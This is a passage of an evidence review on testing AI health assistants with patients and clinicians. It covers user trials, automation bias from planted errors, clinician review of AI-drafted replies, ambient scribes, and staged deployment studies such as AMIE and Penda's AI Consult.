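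How well people did on a topic was largely uncorrelated with the model's exam score on it. This matters more than the size of the gap, since an exam question and a decision about care differ in difficulty anyway. If people had done worst on the topics where the model's exam scores were lowest, a provider could have used the exam to find weak spots. Noise may partly explain the lack of correlation, because only 6 of the questions matched the tinnitus scenario and 10 matched the haemorrhage, so a single question could move a score by 10 points or more.

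In the simulation, GPT-4o played the patient in ten conversations for each pairing. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. They also behaved far more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

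The researchers then used linear regression to see whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship.

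This was a test of one fairly simple simulated patient. It was instructed to use everyday language and keep its messages short, but it wasn't instructed to forget symptoms, misread advice or leave early. A more realistic simulated patient might predict people's results better, but to build one, a provider would need one set of conversations with real people to model it on and another to check its predictions.

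### Objections to the trial

One objection is that the models were already old when the paper appeared in 2026. It is strongest for the level of care, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. Llama 3's users did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone, so better conversations could hardly have helped them without better advice. The objection is weaker for naming conditions, where the models alone already scored 94.9%, so more medical knowledge could add little. Newer models might still lose less accuracy in conversation, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models and human participants. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily help real users.

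There is some evidence that newer models still leave it largely to the patient to decide what to mention. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected prose replies from six of them, and most of the replies contained no question to the patient. The control group is also out of date. AI summaries were uncommon in search results in 2024 but now appear above most health searches, so people told to do whatever they normally would might well read a language model's answer.

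Another objection is that the participants were acting. They had no symptoms, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with real chest pain has more reason to describe it carefully and can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened and in a hurry. The control group was acting too, so the comparison between groups is still fair unless acting affects people's use of a chatbot more than their searching. It might, because a chatbot needs a fuller description than the "sudden headache" a bored participant can type into a search engine.

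The scenarios also covered common conditions, which the NHS website explains well. Chatbots might have a larger advantage when the disease is rare or its symptoms are unusual.

The scoring is open to criticism because it relied on doctors' opinions about invented patients, though this is normal in the field. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* reports that an influential 2015 study had two physicians set the right answers for 45 vignettes, and that most later studies used much the same method. The Oxford trial was careful by that standard, with three doctors who had to agree and four more who worked without knowing the intended answers. Software matched participants' wording to the doctors' lists and made few mistakes when the researchers checked it against 200 responses scored by hand.

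The more serious problem is that neither score measures whether participants chose safely. A participant who called an ambulance for the haemorrhage but wrote only "terrible headache" would get no credit for naming a condition, despite making the decision that could save a life. The score for the level of care counted going to an emergency department when the doctors wanted an ambulance as an error, just as it did staying at home. Participants chose the wrong level of care in 57% of responses, but far fewer than 57% would have put someone in danger. A provider should report how often people choose care that is dangerously slow, as well as how often they miss the exact level.

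### Designs that might do better

Commentators disagree about who should fix the problem. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues that the public needs to learn how to use these tools, and asks whether the NHS should help despite having no obvious mandate. Lessons might well help people who use chatbots often, but a clinic can't count on a patient with chest pain having taken one. Doctors don't need patients to have had lessons, because they ask questions.

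Google researchers have tested whether an assistant that asks more questions does better. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, invited users of the Fitbit app in the United States to discuss their real symptoms with a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions:

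- The basic version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do.
- Two versions asked the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. One kept to a fixed list and the other could skip irrelevant questions.
- Two versions chose their own questions. One gave a list of possible diagnoses at every turn and the other waited until the end.

The researchers counted a version as correct if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported getting from a clinician. The four versions that interviewed the user were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the basic one. The two that asked standard questions reached 77.5% and the two that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A provider could therefore get most of the benefit just by instructing the model to take a history.

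The study also reports that the system's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts. The doctors could not ask their own questions, so this result is little evidence of how the system compares with an ordinary consultation. The reference standard was also weak, because only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis and some may have misremembered or misunderstood it.

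Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or wrong information from users. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, also points to what people typed in. But about half of GPT-4o's loss came after it had mentioned a relevant condition, and a better interview can't recover that half. A list of five possible diagnoses might increase that part of the loss, given how badly the Oxford participants chose from two or three. The Fitbit study can't settle the matter, because it did not measure what users decided to do and had no group without AI.

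An earlier Google study shows that people accept a chatbot asking them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. One was an ordinary Gemini model. The other, called Wayfinding AI, asked for more context and showed its best answer so far in a separate column. Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Interviews with 33 other people suggested that users will wait several turns for an answer if the questions seem relevant.

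Such ratings can't show that the advice was right or that anyone understood it. In the Oxford trial, the people who used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group, but were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

A study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, examined how patients' intentions changed after they used an AI platform for assessing symptoms, and what care they then got. It found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care. Recording both intentions and care is useful because someone who intends to go to hospital may delay going.

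### A user test for the portal assistant

The clinic's earlier tests measured whether the assistant gives the right advice, but a user test would measure whether patients make the right decision after talking to it. The clinic could begin with scenarios, as the Oxford researchers did, because a participant's bad choice would harm nobody.

The clinic should base recruitment on the intended use, which covers registered patients aged 18 or over who write in English about themselves. The Oxford sample resembled the UK population on the characteristics the researchers used to balance it, but everyone in it had signed up to a research website and was probably comfortable typing and following instructions on a screen. The clinic needs to include people who aren't, so it should invite patients by post, by phone and in the waiting room as well as through the portal. It should set minimum numbers for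 patients over 75, those who find reading difficult, those who speak English as a second language and those who have never used the portal. It should exclude staff and anyone with medical training. It should also invite some parents and give them a scenario about a sick child, to see whether they try to use the assistant for it and what happens if they do.

A manufacturer that sells the assistant to many clinics would need to test it with patients from several of them, including clinics an hour from the nearest emergency department.

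The scenarios should include emergencies that people have misjudged before. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* based its vignettes on real cases that had been triaged wrongly and reported to the authorities. The clinic could do the same with its own incident reports. Participants could watch a short video of the patient or hear the story read aloud, then describe the problem from memory. Otherwise some would paste the scenario into the chat, and the test would measure very little.

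The clinic would randomly assign participants to the assistant or to the care it will replace. In the night-time comparison, patients who decide alone should be free to use any help they normally would, including search engines and general chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 44% to 54%, the clinic would need about 390 responses in each group. Forty scenarios with about ten people each would represent the range of emergencies better than ten scenarios with forty each.

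The clinic should record all three steps separately for each conversation. Suppose 400 patients get an emergency scenario and use the assistant, with these invented results.

| Step | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| Patient has an emergency scenario | 400 |
| Assistant learns the decisive facts | 372 |
| Assistant advises emergency care | 364 |
| Patient decides to get emergency care | 316 |

The assistant under-triaged 36 patients, or 9%, above the 2% limit. In total, 84 patients (21%) failed to choose emergency care, including 48 who had received the right advice. Better questions could help up to 28 patients, and better medical reasoning another 8. The clinic would have to find out why the other 48 didn't follow the advice. If they overlooked it, the assistant could put "Call an ambulance now" in the first line, with nothing about antacids below it. If they understood it but were worried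 about the cost or had nobody to look after a grandchild, clearer wording would not be enough.

The clinic's test should also count conversations that go wrong for technical reasons. The Oxford researchers replaced 98 participants after the chatbots failed to respond in time, which made sense for a study of how people use a working chatbot. But the clinic is testing a product, and the product has failed if a patient gives up because the assistant froze.

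If the assistant passes, the next step is to test it with people who have real symptoms. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that vignettes are not enough, and that samples of people already at a clinic or hospital are also inadequate because they miss patients who wrongly stay at home. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record each episode of symptoms and the care they used. The clinic could enrol a few thousand registered patients and follow them until they fall ill.

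Records from a live service are cheaper but harder to interpret. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker that let people choose between a structured questionnaire and a language-model chat. The records include what care users said they would seek. People who choose the chat may differ in age or in how ill they are from those who choose the questionnaire, so the tool might not be the cause of a difference in their plans. The clinic can avoid this problem by randomly assigning enrolled patients to the assistant or the nurse line.

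With real patients, a nurse would have to read each conversation as it happened and phone anyone who might be in danger. Before the nurse calls, the assistant should ask patients what they plan to do, because after the call their decision would also reflect the nurse's advice.

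## Tests with clinicians who use the output

If the assistant misses too many emergencies, or too many patients misread its advice, the clinic could instead have it draft replies for a nurse or doctor to check before sending.

Testing only the drafts would then not be enough, because patients receive whatever the clinician sends. The doctor treating the man with the cough might overrule a draft that correctly identifies lisinopril as the cause, accept one that recommends an antibiotic, or skim a well-written one and miss that it lacks the warning about swelling. Testing the doctor without the model wouldn't reveal these mistakes either. Patil and colleagues argue that the aim should be for the clinician and model to do better together than either would alone, which depends on the interface, the workflow and training as much as on the model.

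For reviewed drafts, the arithmetic is simple:

> Errors that reach patients = (draft error rate × share missed in review) + errors introduced in review

If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, 2% of replies still go out wrong. For 10,000 replies a year, that is 200 wrong replies. If reviewers also introduce a mistake into 0.3% of replies, for example by mistyping a dose while rewording a sentence, the total rises to 230.

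The share of errors that reviewers miss can change when the drafts change. Suppose a better model halves the draft error rate to 2.5%, but the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, read less carefully and catch only 20% of errors. The final error rate is still 2% (2.5% × 80%). A provider therefore can't measure detection once and assume it holds for later versions.

### Trials of advice on diagnosis and treatment

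In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as UpToDate and Google. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, all based on real patients and never publicly released. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

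The same group's *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested management, meaning decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. In this trial, 92 doctors worked through five cases, receiving the information in stages. The scores below are medians for diagnosis and means for management.

| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 74% | 35.7% |
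| Doctors who also had GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

On diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, which scored 92% on its own, did hardly any better than doctors without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Nobody tested why the model's advantage disappeared. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had used a language model less than once a month or never, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 without a doctor. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave points for each finding listed for or against a diagnosis, and a model can produce a thorough list in seconds.

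GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on patient management by 6.5 points after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case and did no better than GPT-4 alone. Longer answers tended to score higher, and graders deducted nothing for wrong statements. Adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points. In a separate analysis, 7.7% of responses written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it were rated as potentially severely harmful. GPT-4 therefore seems to have helped doctors name more of the right actions without making their plans measurably safer.

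Those results are now mostly out of date, and a more recent trial came closer to a real consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of these, chosen at random, software listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the software took 10.7% longer.

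The comparison favoured the software, because the doctors without it could not look anything up and the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the product. The product ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so the trial provides little evidence about the newest models, although it was published in September 2026.

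### When the advice is wrong

Researchers plant errors in the model's output and count how many clinicians follow them, because an average over good and bad advice doesn't show how well clinicians resist the bad advice. Following a planted error is a sign of automation bias, which means checking the output too little.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to judge a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for one group, while the other group got recommendations without errors.

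| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect on the flawed cases must have been larger, because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If the second group matched the first on the sound cases, it chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors who read the wrong advice may have done even worse.

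The trial shows that wrong AI advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice, because every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, provides some evidence that wrong advice is worse than none, since it lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

Cusacovich and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from the software's advice. In consultations where doctors worked without AI, the software still generated suggestions but kept them hidden. When the leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see it and in 38.8% if not. Doctors therefore often reach the same wrong diagnosis unaided, so the software is not responsible for all of the 55.8%. The 17-point difference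 suggests that seeing a wrong suggestion may lead some doctors to adopt it, but it was not statistically significant.

Clinicians may not notice when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, accuracy rose for 65 students after they used AI and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They apparently knew it had changed their minds, but couldn't reliably tell whether the change was for the better. A survey of whether clinicians find a tool helpful therefore can't replace a test with errors planted in the tool's output.

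Tests with planted errors may overstate the share of errors that doctors would catch in practice. Few products give wrong advice in half of all cases, and a doctor who has just spotted two errors will probably read the next recommendation with suspicion.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues published the most relevant test for the clinic's new plan in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any of them before "sending" it.

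The 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. At the clinic's 5% draft error rate, missing two-thirds of errors would leave errors in about 3.3% of the replies sent.

According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. So in many other cases they must have edited the draft but left the error in. A provider that counts edits as proof of careful review would have counted those replies as successes.

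The study was small, and a doctor who knows the patient might catch mistakes that a participant in a simulation would not. The study also had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, who would have made some errors too. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, whereas in a real inbox errors would probably be less frequent and doctors more hurried.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots often didn't use the drafts and edited nearly every one they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. According to *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a paper from Dartmouth, poor drafts can add work, because clinicians have to rewrite them, or can reach patients unedited.

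Dartmouth researchers analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). They haven't yet measured how long doctors spend editing, which Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) lists as future work. Their list of what clinicians' replies contain could help reviewers. It includes a backup plan in case symptoms change, such as telling a patient to call if they feel dizzy. A doctor who checks every draft for a backup plan is more likely to notice that the man with the cough got no warning about swelling.

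### Notes: time saved and accuracy

Ambient scribes have the best evidence from working clinics, but most of it is about time and burnout. *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of them in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which the University of California, Los Angeles, helped to fund, compared two products with usual care. The other trial ran in clinics in two US states, and the software company did not fund it, according to Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second trial's results below come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

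| | California trial | Two-state trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 doctors | 66 practitioners |
| Comparison | DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe, for two months | One scribe, in randomly assigned sequences over 24 weeks |
| Use | 33.5% of visits with DAX, 29.5% with Nabla | 38% of notes |
| Time on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no significant change with DAX | 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day |
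| Accuracy or quality | Doctors noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | Mean quality ratings from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 |

Participants used the scribes for well under half of their visits or notes, so the effect per note may be larger than these averages. Work exhaustion fell in the two-state trial, and the California trial also found possible improvements. A larger study without random assignment followed 8,581 clinicians at five institutions. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. One of the researchers says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such modest savings probably can't fully explain changes in burnout.

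Time saved doesn't measure accuracy. A doctor can finish sooner because the draft is good or because they didn't read it properly. Asking doctors how often they noticed inaccuracies doesn't measure accuracy either, since they can't report the ones they missed.

For a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribe products and 18 clinicians produced from recordings of the same five primary care visits (RT Magazine, *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*). Thirty raters scored the notes for accuracy and other qualities without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, recorded with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the products averaged 20.3 (EMJ, *Doctors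 Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*).

That is a serious weakness in the drafts, but the study doesn't show what the notes would have been like after a doctor had edited them. Because the clinicians were taking part in a test, they also probably wrote better notes than they would at the end of a long day. The results also depend on what the AI is compared with. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared an AI scribe with human scribes. The AI's notes were about as good for adults but worse for children, and doctors spent more time in the notes when they used the AI.

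Careful editing can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

The 88% figure may not apply to today's scribes. Speech-recognition errors often leave an odd word in the sentence, while a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly. Omissions, the more common kind of major error in the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, are even harder to spot. To measure how well the doctor and scribe work together, a provider would need to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits, for doctors who use the scribe and doctors who don't.

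### Interfaces and training that may help

The most direct evidence that design can reduce automation bias comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

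The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well on errors the product makes itself. Other models can probably spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted into a sound answer, but they can make the same mistakes as the product. The light would then be green, and the doctor would be more confident in the wrong answer. A provider would need to test the cue on errors the product has made.

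The form of an explanation also affects clinicians' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 real cases with scans. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news summary, reports that step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. When the reasoning is laid out in steps, a radiologist can check each one against the scan. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations can also increase trust in wrong recommendations.

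Another approach is to change how the doctor and the model work together. *From Tool to Teammate* gave GPT-4 standing instructions to collaborate on the diagnosis, because doctors had earlier done worse with the model than it did alone. According to Cusacovich and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that gains may depend more on such workflows, or on training, than on access to a model.

The effect of training doctors to use language models is hard to judge because trials often train every participant. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 participants had completed training, so the trial can't separate its effect from the model's. To do that, researchers would have to assign only some doctors to training, then give both groups the same flawed advice. The planted-error trial from 2025 shows that doctors can still be misled by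 such advice after 20 hours of training.

### Whether human review makes a system safe

A reviewer can make a system safer, since even the doctors in the message study caught about a third of the faulty drafts. The share that reviewers need to catch depends on how many drafts are wrong. If a clinic accepts errors in at most 0.5% of replies and 5% of drafts are wrong, reviewers have to catch 90% of the faulty drafts, far more than those doctors did. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, catching half is enough. The clinic should set a separate limit for severe errors, because reviewers might catch nearly every typing mistake and still overlook the missing warning about swelling.

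Before relying on review, the clinic has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. It could add faulty drafts to the normal queue, with errors modelled on mistakes the assistant has made, including omissions. Software would have to stop any faulty reply from reaching a patient. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 50% to 70%, so with a 5% draft error rate, between 1.5% and 2.5% of replies would still be sent with errors. Comparing drafts with the final replies would show how many new errors the reviewers introduced. The clinic should also check a sample of replies that doctors wrote from scratch, because those contain errors too.

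The clinic needs to measure review time on the same replies, from when the reviewer opens the draft to when they send it, including any time spent checking the record. If the average falls from 60 seconds to 20 over three months, the reviewers may have become more efficient or stopped reading the drafts, and the clinic can only distinguish the two by checking the detection rate.

Detection may also fall as reviewers get used to drafts that are nearly always right. The trials described here can't show how fast, because their participants worked with the planted errors for only an hour or so. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses the nearest evidence, a study of mammogram reading in which a run of correct advice built up trust before the errors began. The clinic could run a similar test by planting errors in the first month and again in the sixth. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in detection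 from 60% to 45%, it would need about 170 planted errors in each month, and more if some reviewers are much more careful than others. But the clinic sends only about 830 replies a month, so one draft in five would contain a planted error, and the reviewers would soon be on their guard. A manufacturer could spread the errors over many clinics and keep them rare in each.

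## Studies in working clinics

The clinic has tested its assistant on old messages, simulated patients, volunteers with invented symptoms and reviewers who were shown planted errors. It still doesn't know what happens to sick patients who use the assistant, whether or not they then get treatment. To find out, it has to run the assistant in normal service. Researchers usually do this in steps, so that few patients depend on a system before there is some evidence that it is safe.

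*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting with silent running for high-risk uses. It suggests a limited release, with close monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance, when the output directly influences what users do. A randomised trial is the strongest test but isn't always feasible.

| | Silent running | Supervised use | Randomised trial |
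|---|---|---|---|
| What patients receive | Usual care only | The system's questions or advice, with a clinician watching or checking | Either the system or usual care |
| What researchers measure | Agreement with clinicians, missed emergencies, technical failures | Interruptions, corrections, unfinished conversations, later diagnoses | Patients' health, harms and use of care |
| What would stop the study | Too many dangerous errors in the hidden output | Danger or distress in one conversation, or a pattern across several | More harm in one group than in the other |
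| What it can establish | That the system copes with live cases | That serious problems are not common under supervision | That the system makes patients better or worse off |

### Silent running

Silent running is more realistic than a test on past records. The system gets half-finished notes, and later results can't leak into the record because they don't exist yet. The system's mistakes can't hurt anyone as long as its output stays hidden.

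*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a version of this method in Singapore. Five nurses and five junior doctors who prepare patients for surgery made their decisions as usual, asking a senior doctor when necessary. They could consult the chatbot only after deciding, and they recorded whether each of its answers agreed with the senior doctor's advice. This order protects patients, but it probably makes the test a little too easy, because someone who has just discussed a case with a senior doctor knows which facts matter and will type a better question than someone who is still unsure.

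*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red alert. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the other half, whose hidden alerts provided a baseline. In about 40% of the visits with hidden alerts, the last alert in at least one category was red, meaning that the clinician had not fixed a problem the tool rated as serious.

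Hiding a tool's output can also put researchers in a difficult position. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed the alerts. Nobody could have checked every alert in time, since about 7,600 of the visits with hidden output ended with a red alert. Before running a tool silently, a provider should still decide whether anyone will read the hidden output, how soon, and which warnings justify telling the clinician.

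If the clinic ran its portal assistant silently on the nurses' conversations with patients, it would collect 1,000 conversations in about five weeks, including roughly 50 emergencies. The clinic might decide beforehand to stop if the assistant under-triages four or more of those 50. An assistant that met the 2% limit would have less than a 2% chance of under-triaging that many.

### AMIE with real patients

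In supervised use, patients see the system's output and a clinician stands by to correct it. The most detailed example is the first study to test AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, with real patients instead of actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, released as a preprint in March. *The Lancet* published the final version in October.

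The study ran from April to November 2025 at a Boston primary care practice that belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem, then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. The practice sent the doctor a transcript and a summary before the visit.

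Only adults who were already patients of the practice could take part. They needed English as their main language, an account on the patient portal, and a laptop or desktop computer. They could have only one main complaint, which triage staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint.

During the study, patients booked 1,452 urgent visits at the practice; 114 patients started a session with AMIE and 100 finished. Twelve didn't finish because of technical problems, system failures or departures from the protocol. Of the other two, one turned out to want help with a pregnancy-related problem and one with a mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for each visit. An unsupervised product would have to recognise such cases itself. Two of the 100 who finished missed their appointments,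 which left 98 for the analysis. The participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

A physician watched each chat live on a shared screen. The seven physicians who took turns had instructions to stop a chat in any of four situations:

- Someone was in immediate danger of harm, including self-harm.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
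- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers reviewed all the transcripts from the first ten patients before recruiting more.

No physician stopped a chat, but the preprint describes three smaller interventions. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. These interventions may be more informative than the absence of stops, because a physician who noticed a mistake could wait a few minutes and correct it afterwards.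 Patients who use a product at home have no physician to make these corrections.

No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. At the portal's 10,000 conversations a year, that would be about 300 conversations that a doctor would want to stop. The evidence for any single version of AMIE is weaker, because after 50 chats the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to fix slow replies. Fifty chats without a stop give an upper bound of about 6%. Since staff had already filtered out the emergencies, the study provides almost no evidence about under-triage.

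To measure diagnostic accuracy, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's record eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among AMIE's first three suggestions for 75% of patients and was the first for 56%. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference standard was the judgement of a clinician who might have read AMIE's suggestions before the visit. This could have inflated AMIE's accuracy, which was higher for these patients, although the difference was not significant.

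AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers hid from both patient and doctor so that it could not influence care. Other physicians compared AMIE's plans with the doctors' plans without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only what the patient had typed. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this lack of context led AMIE to consider more diagnoses and therefore propose less practical and more expensive investigations. The comparison can't show how good the doctors' plans would have been without AMIE.

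Doctors who read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. In interviews, doctors said that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport came more quickly. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasised this. But everyone in this single-arm study used AMIE, so nobody knows how the same visits would have gone without it. The patients were also volunteers who knew a doctor was watching. Even so, fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential, and they tended to rate the conversations lower than patient actors had in earlier studies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employs many of the researchers.

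The study is good evidence that a practice can use such a system with selected patients under close supervision, but a doctor has to watch every chat from start to finish. Brodeur and colleagues mention a less demanding arrangement at Alan Health, where a physician has to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. That would be fine for the man with the cough, but it could delay help for the woman with the heart attack. The portal assistant would need live supervision at first, or at least an immediate alert to a nurse whenever a patient mentions a dangerous symptom.

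### AI Consult at Penda Health

AI Consult advises clinicians, so patients never see its output. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care at Penda. The tool runs on GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines. Red alerts appear as pop-ups that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore.

The rollout study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors than clinicians without it.

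| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
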